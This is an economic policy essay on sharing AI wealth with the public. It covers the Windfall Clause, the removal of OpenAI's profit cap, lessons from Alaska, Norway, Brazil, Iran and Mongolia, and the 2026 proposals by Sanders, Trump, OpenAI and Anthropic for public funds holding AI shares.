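Norway has preserved its fund's capital without dividend recipients who would have a reason to defend it, but it may be a poor model for countries that lack its consensus among parties. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a US research centre, points to Canada's public pension fund. Politicians can change the law governing that fund only with broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. A country with less trust could use a similar rule to require the consent that Norwegian parties have given voluntarily.

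Protecting a fund's capital does not guarantee citizens a share of its income. Norway's 2027 budget proposal includes 85 billion kroner for Ukraine, according to the governing party's summary, Arbeiderpartiet's *Arbeiderparti-regjeringens forslag til statsbudsjett*. That equals 14% of the planned withdrawal from the fund, or about 15,000 kroner per resident. Many Norwegians support the aid, and because they receive no dividend, nobody can object that the aid reduced theirs. A future government could also cut hospitals or pensions without reducing the fund's capital or breaking the fiscal rule. To guarantee people an income from a fund, a state needs a second rule that divides each year's withdrawal. Norway has never adopted one, and Alaska's legislature has not followed its own since 2016.

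## OpenAI's profit cap and the windfall clause

Some people hope that AI firms will voluntarily promise to share future profits with the public. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019 by capping what its investors could earn. It removed the cap in October 2025, while it was still losing money, so no profits were ever shared under the promise.

### How the windfall clause would work

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at the University of Oxford, develops a general version of such a promise. An AI firm would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they became enormous relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The paper defines a windfall as a yearly profit above about 1% of gross world product. This definition depends only on the size of the profit, so a firm that had to invest trillions to earn it would still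 owe the money.

The windfall clause's illustrative rates work like income tax brackets. The last two columns of the table apply them to a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060. The OECD projects that world product will be $268 trillion that year (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of world product | Share of profit in this bracket donated | Firm's profit in this bracket | Donation |
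|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| 10–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would donate $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profit. That would come to about $49 each if shared among ten billion people.

World product is now roughly $120 trillion, so the 20% rate would start at a yearly profit of $1.2 trillion. A firm that earned $200 billion would owe only $0.8 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues set the thresholds high because they wanted a promise that firms could afford to make. They also wrote that they were not very confident anyone should adopt the clause. No leading AI firm appears to have signed one.

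The money would go to a "distributor", an organisation that signs the contract with the firm and decides how to spend the donations. Among other options, *The Windfall Clause* sketches a trust that would resemble a universal basic income. But it advises against spending everything that way, because some health programmes do more good per dollar than cash.

### Why a firm might sign and a court might enforce it

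O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing the clause would benefit a firm immediately, while the cost would come decades later, if ever. Idealistic researchers might prefer to work for a signatory. In one study that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to tax a signatory heavily or seize its assets.

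"The Windfall Clause" illustrates the cost of the commitment with a firm that has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. If the firm discounts future costs at 10% a year, the whole commitment costs it about $650 million in present value. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $447 million that year.

The same arithmetic implies that firms will lose interest in the clause as their prospects improve. With a 20% chance of a windfall, the cost rises to $13 billion, and if payments could also start after ten years instead of 41, to about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this problem and called the project time-sensitive.

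A shareholder might sue, arguing that directors had no right to give so much away. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely overrule business decisions but expect donations to be reasonable. They have used the limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. A very large windfall donation would exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm signed. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, but that does not make the original grant excessive.

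The firm itself might also refuse to pay. American courts often enforce a promise to a charity even if the charity gives nothing in return. Some states require the charity to have acted on the promise, and setting up a distributor would probably meet that requirement. Small early payments would make it harder for the firm to claim later that it had never meant to be bound. The contract could also count subsidiaries' profits and require a firm that sold its AI business to a non-signatory to hand over part of the sale price.

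This legal case is plausible, but no court has tested it. It also assumes that courts could still enforce a judgment against one of the world's most powerful organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that courts might not be able to. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, doubt that citizens would by then be strong enough to demand their share.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

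OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power, so it announced a "capped-profit" company that the nonprofit would control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch explained that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the investment had returned $1 billion.

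Employees' profit shares had caps too. OpenAI negotiated a cap with each investor and expected to set lower ones in later rounds. It expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff. But it also warned in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

By 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects press reports from 2023 indicating that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times becomes 249 times after five years and 619 times after ten. An investor would reach the cap only if the investment grew faster than 20% a year for long enough to catch up, and few companies grow that fast for decades.

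### How the cap came to an end

O'Keefe and colleagues had warned that investors might prefer firms that had not promised to share their profits. OpenAI met this problem in late 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured without profit caps, according to Fortune (2026). After the next round, investors could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines (Obsolete, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*).

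OpenAI at first considered ending the nonprofit's control altogether. Page Hedley, a former employee, helped organise open letters that urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, oversee charities, and these two could have gone to court to block the change. In a dossier published in June 2025, two watchdog groups argued that restructuring would weaken OpenAI's legal obligations. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) summarises the dossier.

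In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* reports that Delaware's attorney general implied she had a role in the reversal. OpenAI still planned to replace its capped profit shares with ordinary stock.

Both attorneys general let this plan proceed in October 2025, on conditions listed in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors. When making safety decisions, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release. The nonprofit must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it accepts any limit on its powers. Hedley welcomed the safety conditions but noted that the nonprofit and the company had almost identical boards. The conditions did not restore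 the cap or require the nonprofit to spend a minimum amount each year.

### What the Foundation received

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. It pays off only if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of almost 17% a year. The further the price exceeds that level, the more shares the Foundation gets, but OpenAI did not disclose the formula.

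Taylor (2025), the board's chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI risks. He gave no deadline for spending the money.

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That made it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total has almost certainly grown since, because investors valued the company more highly in 2026. Divided among about 340 million US residents, $167 billion is roughly $490 each.

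No resident has a claim to that $490, and most of the wealth exists only on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026, it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to ifeng's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the US rule that generally requires private foundations to distribute about 5% of their assets a year. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% would be over $8 billion.

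### What each arrangement would pay

The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated that the old caps allowed investors and employees about $272 billion in total, a figure that appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. On that estimate, the nonprofit would have received everything the company paid out beyond that amount. If the caps had risen by 20% a year for ten years, the threshold would have been $1,684 billion. The table compares both versions of the caps with the 26% stake, excluding the warrant.

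| Total the company eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's share with fixed caps | Nonprofit's share after ten years of rising caps | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,728 billion | $316 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,728 billion | $3,316 billion | $1,300 billion |
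| $10 trillion | $9,728 billion | $8,316 billion | $2,600 billion |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit does better under the new arrangement if the total is below about $368 billion, and worse above that. With rising caps, the threshold is about $2.3 trillion. The warrant reduces the nonprofit's shortfall at high values but does not eliminate it. At a company value of $5 trillion, it could reportedly bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars, but even an extra $500 billion would leave the Foundation with $1.8 trillion, compared with $3.3 trillion under the rising caps or $4.7 trillion under the fixed caps.

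These figures are rough. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and OpenAI has since raised a great deal of money, so the true dividing line with fixed caps is probably higher than $368 billion. The Foundation's 26% stake will also shrink whenever the company issues new shares to others.

Uncertainty about OpenAI's future, by contrast, makes the old claim worth more. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of paying out $5 trillion and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Its average payout is then $500 billion, about what investors thought the company was worth in October 2025. The 26% stake is worth $130 billion on average, while the old claim with fixed caps is worth $473 billion, about twice what the $500 billion row suggests. The nonprofit gave up most of its gains from an enormous success, the case OpenAI had designed the cap for, in return for more money from a modest one.

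Even so, the Foundation's 26% stake is worth far more than a windfall clause with the 2020 brackets. If a company worth $5 trillion earned $200 billion a year, the Foundation's share of the profit would be $52 billion, while the clause would require a donation of $0.8 billion. The clause would bring in more than the stake only if the company's profits exceeded about 13% of gross world product.

### OpenAI's reasons and the replies

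Altman wrote in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world of many great AGI companies. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had not invested because of its nonprofit governance. Taylor added in his announcement that the Foundation now has access to large resources before AGI arrives. This is a real advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit had to wait until investors had received their full returns, and it started 2025 with only about $14 million.

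Obsolete replies to Altman that if competition keeps profits modest, no investor will reach the cap and keeping it costs them nothing. Investors would fight to remove it only if they thought they might reach it. The argument is good, but some investors may have wanted ordinary shares that are easy to value and sell. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment does not really restrict fundraising. His point holds for the first investors but is weaker for later ones, whose caps were apparently below ten times their investment.

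The hardest objection to answer comes from Mowshowitz, who argues that OpenAI did not have to lift the caps on money it had already raised, even if new investors would accept only uncapped shares. He estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion and calls this theft. Microsoft, an early investor, could have blocked the restructuring, and it agreed in return for its stake and new partnership terms. That helps explain why early investors did so well, but it does not show that the nonprofit got a fair price.

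The public could still come out ahead if removing the cap made OpenAI much more valuable. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the Foundation's stake is worth $260 billion. Under the fixed caps, the nonprofit would have received that amount from a company worth $532 billion, so removing the cap would have to nearly double OpenAI's value for the public to break even. At a value of $5 trillion, removing the cap would have to more than triple the company's value. OpenAI has published no evidence of an effect that large.

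The nonprofit was poorly placed to bargain because it both controlled the company and was due to receive the promised money. Its board approved the new terms unanimously. An independent distributor, like the one O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, could have refused or held out for more. The investors were few and could withhold billions, while the intended beneficiaries had no contract and had never received a payment they could miss. In Pierson's terms, the change imposed a large but uncertain loss on everyone and gave a definite gain to a small, organised group.

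### Other pledges by firms and founders

Firms have offered to share windfalls before, sometimes to avoid criticism. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Google announced in 2004 that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work "in some form". It followed through the next year, when it was already highly profitable.

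Personal pledges differ in how binding they are. Billionaires who join the Giving Pledge say they will donate more than half their wealth, but nobody can make them do it. The Founders Pledge, by contrast, commits technology entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia went further and gave its shares away, 98% to a nonprofit and the other 2%, with all the voting rights, to a trust. A transfer of shares is harder to reverse than a promise about future profits. OpenAI later offered shares to the government.

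Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This is a much larger share than the windfall clause would take from a firm, but the essay described no contract that would let anyone enforce the pledge. The founders can still change their minds about any wealth they have not already given to charity, and they decide which causes receive the money.

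## What lasting and short-lived transfers have in common

According to Persily, a resident who received every Alaskan dividend would have collected about $54,000 by autumn 2026. OpenAI's profit cap never paid anyone. The table compares these and the other cases, and its last three columns apply the three measures of durability. A concentrated cost is a loss large enough to give one identifiable group a reason to fight the arrangement.

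| Case | Source of money | Legal form and end date | Indexed to prices | Widest coverage | Justification | Concentrated cost | Survival in law | Real value | Coverage since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stimulus cheques | Borrowing | Three laws, one payment each | No | Most of the population | Emergency relief | None | Ended in 2021 | Too brief to judge | Ended |
| US child tax credit, 2021 expansion | Borrowing | One-year sunset | No | Most families with children | Relief, child poverty | None | Lapsed after a year | Too brief to judge | Poorest families lost the full credit |
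| Brazil's emergency aid and larger Bolsa Família | Borrowing, general budget | Temporary aid, then a permanent programme | No | 44% of households | Relief, then poverty | None | Larger benefit survives | Average nearly three times that of 2019 | About a quarter of households |
| Alaska's dividend | Fund earnings | Formula in law, yearly appropriation, no end date | No, formula follows fund income | Nearly all residents | Owners' share | High earners, if taxes paid for it in full | In force since 1982 | About 40% below the late 1990s | 84% of residents |
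| Iran's 2010 payments | Dearer energy, printed money | Law with no end date | No | About 95% | Compensation for higher prices | Heavy users of fuel | Lasted over a decade | Down at least 89% by 2022 | Richest tenth left out of the 2022 payment |
| Mongolia's universal payments | Mining income, advances, debt | Fund law, due to end after the 2012 election | No | All citizens | Share of mining wealth | State coal company | Ended after two and a half years | Too brief to judge | Children only |
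| Alberta's 2006 cheque | Budget surplus | Single payment | No | All residents | Share of a boom | None | Never repeated | Too brief to judge | Ended |
| Norway's oil fund (no cash payment) | Fund returns | Agreement between parties, no end date | No, limit follows fund value | All residents, through services | Saving for public services | None | Followed since 2001 | Withdrawals have grown | All residents |
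| OpenAI's profit cap | Future profits | Contracts with investors | No | Nobody paid | Benefit to all humanity | Investors | Removed in 2025 | Nothing paid | Nothing paid |

No cash transfer in the table did well on all three measures. Alaska's and Iran's lasted longest but lost much of their value. Brazil's gained value but left out millions of people who had received the emergency aid.

### Universal coverage

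Many supporters of universal benefits rely on Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme's argument, in *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998), that the amount a country redistributes depends on who benefits. If only poor people receive money, middle-class voters gain by siding with the rich against higher taxes. If the middle class benefits too, it will support a larger budget. Suppose a targeted programme spends $10 billion a year, all of it on the poorest fifth. An equal payment to everyone would give that fifth only 20 cents of each dollar, but they would still receive more if the budget exceeded $50 billion.

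This argument supports a citizen dividend less than it seems to, because a dividend pays everyone the same amount. Palme and Korpi concluded that equal payments to all also do less to reduce inequality than benefits that rise with earnings. A small flat pension, for example, leads well-paid workers to arrange private cover, which gives them less reason to pay for the public pension.

Later research has weakened the argument further. *Two decades after Korpi and Palme's "paradox of redistribution"* (Gugushvili and Laenen, 2021) reviewed the evidence for each step. Countries with more universal benefits tend to spend more, and their voters are more supportive of redistribution. But researchers have found little sign of the predicted alliance between the middle and working classes. The original study, based on 11 rich democracies in the 1980s, had not tested for this alliance. Lane Kenworthy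 repeated the comparison with later data and found that the link between universal benefits and redistribution had disappeared by 2005. Gugushvili and Laenen concluded that a universal design "is not a safeguard against cuts".

US spending suggests the same. *Targeting vs. Universalism, and Other Factors That Affect Social Programs' Political Strength* (Greenstein, 2022) compares programmes that do not need yearly appropriations. From 1979 to 2019, spending on the targeted programmes rose by 280% after adjusting for inflation and population growth, compared with 154% for the three main universal ones. Greenstein thinks targeted programmes were easier to expand because they cost less. Rising medical costs also contributed to the growth, so spending growth is an imperfect measure of political strength. In July 2025, Congress cut two of the largest targeted programmes, Medicaid and food assistance.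 The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that federal cuts also put pressure on the states, which run many of these programmes.

Greenstein also found larger differences within each group than between the two groups. The two programmes that did worst, cash welfare and unemployment insurance, gave cash to people many voters thought should be working.

A programme can also start with the poor and grow. *The Paradox of Redistribution in Time* (Garcia-Fuente, 2021) uses 479 household surveys from 53 countries. Countries such as Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose benefits had focused on the poor, came to redistribute more as they included people higher up the income scale. Countries that began with generous benefits for the better-off, many of them in Latin America, rarely extended much to the poor. This partly supports Palme and Korpi, because broader programmes grew larger, but it also suggests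 that starting with the poor doesn't stop a programme from growing.

Universal coverage did little to protect the US cheques or Mongolia's and Iran's payments. Brazil could afford its higher payments partly because it covered fewer people. Paying R$600 a month to all 68 million people who received the emergency aid would cost about R$490 billion a year, compared with R$180 billion for Bolsa Família now.

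### Ownership and the "oil to cash" argument

Alaska presents its dividend as an owner's share, but that did not prevent the cuts since 2016. In *Owning It*, De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) distinguish feeling that something is yours from owning it in law. An employee may think of a work computer as hers although it belongs to the firm. Alaskans may feel the same way about the dividend, although the law gives them no automatic claim to it.

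Supporters of dividends hope that a sense of ownership will also make people watch what the government does with the rest of the revenue. In *Oil to Cash*, Moss (2011) proposed that poor countries with new oil or mineral wealth pay some of it directly to citizens. Governments funded by oil do not need to tax their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. In a brief with the same title, Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz (2015) divided the plan into three steps. The government puts resource revenue into a separate, transparent fund, pays every citizen an equal dividend on fixed dates under a published formula, and taxes back part of the dividend.

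In their example, a country of 10 million people earns $1 billion from its resources. The government keeps half and divides the rest, so each citizen gets $50 and pays $10 of it in tax. The government ends up with $600 million. It would be simpler to keep $600 million from the start and pay everyone $40, but Moss and his co-authors prefer the tax because they expect people to demand more from a government that spends their own money.

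*Direct Redistribution, Taxation, and Accountability in Oil-Rich Economies* (Devarajan, Ehrhart and colleagues, 2011) found that governments spend more efficiently where citizens scrutinise them more, but this does not show that a dividend would increase scrutiny. Gillies, who studied the politics of such dividends, warned against taking their benefits for granted. A government also has little reason to give up control of resource income while it is plentiful. *Taxation, Accountability, and Cash Transfers* (Devarajan and Do) suggests that this may change as that income declines and the government needs people to pay taxes.

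Experiments have tested whether a sense of ownership makes people hold leaders to account. In games in Uganda, de la Cuesta and colleagues had one player, the "leader", decide how much to put into a group fund, and let another pay to punish the leader for giving too little. Players were more willing to punish when told that part of the fund was theirs, and they then cared about oil and aid money as much as tax money. A national survey experiment in Uganda gave weaker results. *Public Resources and Accountability* (Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports no significant effect on behaviour in the full sample.

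Alvarado and colleagues ran their own experiment in Peruvian villages that receive mining revenue. Their messages slightly increased people's sense of owning local tax revenue but not mining revenue. Those who felt more ownership of the taxes were more willing to say they would monitor the local government, but no more likely to take action that required time or effort. The result fits Moss's view that taxes matter, but it suggests it is hard to make people feel they own a windfall through messages. A regular payment might work better, but none of these experiments tested one.

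Even without a dividend, information may give people some of the same motivation to monitor public money. In an Indonesian experiment by Laura Paler, described by Alvarado and colleagues, people were more willing to monitor a budget funded by taxes than one funded by a windfall. The difference disappeared once both groups learned how officials had spent the money. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* reports that support for paying out gas revenue as cash fell sharply after voters discussed the options with experts. Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues report that the discussions also increased support for independent oversight of the revenue.

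None of these cases combined all three of Moss's steps. Alaska took the first two, and its residents' defence of the fund's earnings from 1999 to 2016 is the best evidence for his argument. Since then, the size of the dividend has dominated the debate. Johnston (2026) reported that four of five speakers at a forum in Anchorage thought the dividend had distorted the state's fiscal policy, while the fifth thought it was all that kept the state in touch with reality. Some Mongolian shareholders demanded information about the coal company, but recipients have generally watched their own payments much more closely than the revenue.

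### What funds and laws protect

Alaska and Norway have preserved their funds' capital, but Alberta's fund lost real value and politicians drained Nauru's and Venezuela's. A fund therefore needs a limit on withdrawals that politicians either respect or cannot easily change. But as Alaska shows, such a limit does not protect the dividend.

Legal guarantees have the same problem, because each one protects something specific. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, Brazil's constitution guarantees poor people an income but doesn't specify its size, and Iran's government promised only a fixed number of rials. McCabe, an Alaskan legislator who campaigns for larger dividends, points out that the legislature replaced the word "transfer" with "appropriation" in state law in 2018, which made its control of the dividend explicit. None of the three protects a payment's real value in its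 constitution, so nobody can tell from these cases whether such a guarantee would hold.

Automatic funding is easier to assess. Greenstein found that, excluding defence and veterans' health care, real US spending per person on programmes that need yearly appropriations rose by only 1.8% over 40 years. Spending on targeted programmes with permanent funding almost quadrupled. Congress may have given permanent funding to the programmes it already favoured, so the contrast probably overstates the effect of permanent funding.

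End dates also matter. Alaska's and Iran's payments had none and outlasted the governments that introduced them, while the enlarged US child tax credit and Mongolia's universal payments ended on schedule. Brazil's extra R$200 is an exception because it continued past its end date. Politicians tend to put end dates on benefits they do not expect to keep, so an end date may be partly a symptom of weak support.

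### Elections and organised interests

Electoral competition pushes politicians to promise more, whether or not they can pay. It helped preserve the higher benefit in Brazil, where candidates were competing over a payment that families already received. But it led Mongolia's parties to promise money the country did not have, without a working programme in place.

In Alaska the effect of elections is less clear. *Politicized?*, an article on the conservative news site Must Read Alaska, argued that dividends are higher in election years. From 2017 to 2026 they averaged about $1,760 in election years and $1,230 in other years. But most of the gap comes from 2022, when oil prices were high. Without that year, the election-year average is about $1,370. *Welfare by design* (Marinova and Hellwig, 2026) reports that research on whether voters reward larger benefits and punish cuts has also produced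 mixed results.

Organised opposition explains some failures better than others. Investors stood to gain a lot from removing OpenAI's cap, and employers wanted to end the US unemployment supplement. But no group stood to lose much from Alberta's cheque or the US child tax credit, and those ended too. Organised support may matter more. Greenstein notes that hospitals defend Medicaid and food retailers defend food assistance because they earn money from those programmes. Cash is spent in so many places that no industry has the same reason to defend it.

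### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations. The table's six explanatory features would allow 64 combinations even if each had only two possible values. Several features also occur together. The US cheques were emergency relief, paid for by borrowing and authorised one at a time, so nobody can say how long they would have lasted if only one of those features had been different.

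The cases are also unusually well known, often because something dramatic happened to them. Governments extended few of the pandemic programmes in Gentilini's survey, so Brazil's lasting increase was probably an exception. The countries' political systems differ too. One senator could block the US child tax credit, Iran's government could suppress protests by force, and Norway's parties expected to share power.

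The result also depends on the date of the assessment. Alaska's dividend would have passed all three tests in 2015, but by 2016 it had failed the test of value. Newer arrangements, such as Mongolia's citizen accounts, have not yet been through a long downturn.

### Conditions for a lasting transfer

A condition is "well supported" here if several cases fit it and the exceptions have a clear explanation. It is "suggestive" if the evidence fits but has other plausible explanations, and "unsupported" if the cases contradict it.

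- No end date, and no need for a new law before each payment: well supported for survival in law.
- An amount that rises with prices: well supported for real value, since Iran's fixed payment and Brazil's fixed minimum both lost value. Whether politicians would keep the indexation is untested.
- Payments that cost no more than a dedicated source of income brings in: suggestive. Iran and Mongolia broke this condition and ran into trouble, but Brazil's benefit has survived on general revenue and borrowing.
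- Money that goes out without a yearly appropriation: suggestive, mainly from Alaska and US federal spending.
- Parties that compete to keep an existing payment: suggestive, mainly from Brazil.
- An organised group with a strong interest in defending the payment: suggestive, mainly from US pensions, Medicaid and food assistance.
- Universal coverage as sufficient protection: unsupported.
- A sense of ownership as sufficient protection: unsupported.
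- A dedicated fund as sufficient protection for the payment: unsupported, although a fund with a respected withdrawal limit can protect the capital.

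## The 2026 proposals for public funds holding AI shares

In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic all proposed ways for the public to gain from shares in AI firms. Sanders estimated that his bill could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, while the stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government would yield about $6 a person. By early December, only Anthropic had set shares aside, in a fund that it owns.

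### Sanders's tax on shares

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, which would pay in their own stock. According to his summary of the bill, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company that loses money would owe the tax too. The public would own half of each firm, and an investor's 10% stake would shrink to 5%.

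AI companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split in two. The AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend to it or share directors with it, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Google would presumably have to separate its Gemini models from its search engine, although it uses the models in search. Companies could not avoid the tax by moving their legal home abroad if people in the United States still ran them.

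A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. One seat would go to a labour representative, and others to experts in AI safety and in running large funds. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and it could use its shareholder votes to block company decisions. Sanders told reporters that it could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses. Pursuing the commission's goals can reduce the payments, because a company that keeps workers it could replace will usually have less profit to share.

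Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that companies trained their models on billions of books, videos and conversations, so the public that produced this material should own part of the result. In his summary, he cites Alaska's $1,000 dividend of 2025 as a precedent but does not mention that the state's own formula would have paid far more.

### Whether the fund could pay $1,000 a person

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders used June share values to estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,030 for each of 340 million residents. These payments would use the entire payout, but the bill also assigns the money to health care, education and housing. If Congress spent half on services, each person would get about $515. The headline of Reason's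 *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the payment as monthly. Monthly payments of $1,000 would cost $4.1 trillion a year and use up the whole fund in less than two years.

Even the yearly $1,000 depends on cash that the companies may not have. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. The fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, so the money would have to come from dividends. Because other shareholders would own half the shares and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, or 5% of their combined value of $14 trillion, for the fund to receive $350 billion. Large American companies typically pay between 1% and 2%, and fast-growing ones often pay nothing. At 1%, the fund would receive $70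 billion, or about $206 per resident, before any spending on services.

The commission could use its votes to press for larger dividends, but the companies would then have less to invest in growth, which Sanders expects to raise the payments later. The $7 trillion estimate also assumes that the law would not lower share prices. If investors valued the companies 30% lower because a public commission held half the votes, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and the full payout would be about $720 a person.

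### OpenAI's offer and Trump's partnership

OpenAI had suggested a public fund before Sanders did. Its April 2026 paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", including people who own no investments. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman was floating the more specific idea that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to a US sovereign fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). trend.at's *OpenAI will US-Regierung Anteile übertragen* (2026) described the idea as a response to growing political pressure and said it was unclear whether rivals such as Anthropic would agree.

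A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Paying out 5% of that each year would provide $2.1 billion, or $6.25 per US resident. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5%, the stakes would be worth about $700 billion, and the same annual payout rate would provide only $103 per resident.

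Trump has supported public stakes without saying how they would work. In early June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the industry. He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI as possible partners, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Later that month he said such stakes would make Americans rich, as Hale (2026) reported in *'It would make 'em rich'*.

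Trump's administration has instead bought or negotiated stakes in individual companies. By 1 December it had acquired shares in 41 of them, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump had reportedly raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. But government shareholdings do not entitle residents to payments. Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quoted by Leddy, points out that an executive order cannot create one. Congress would have to create the fund and decide whether any of its income went to households.

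Neither route had produced a fund by late October, when Hornstein wrote in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some large public pension plans would profit from AI shares long before the proposals produced any results. OpenAI's financial position had weakened by December. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that its annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, that it had lost $13.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter, and that it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The $850 billion valuation may therefore be too high. A company that needs cash may also find it easier to give away shares than to pay dividends on them.

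Sanders's bill had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats have not committed to taking half of the industry.

### Anthropic's own fund

Anthropic stayed out of the June discussions about public stakes, according to Tech Times. Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that month that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could finance a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, a form of universal basic capital.

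In October, shortly before it sold shares to the public, the company announced a fund of its own. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) says both companies present such plans as a necessary response to the disruption AI could cause. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company would commit 5% of its shares and might use them for large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address, though a payment to one group of workers would not be a universal transfer.

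Anthropic said that roughly 20% of its shares in total would go to the public good. That figure includes the new 5% commitment, the founders' earlier pledges and an existing programme in which the company matches employees' donations of shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

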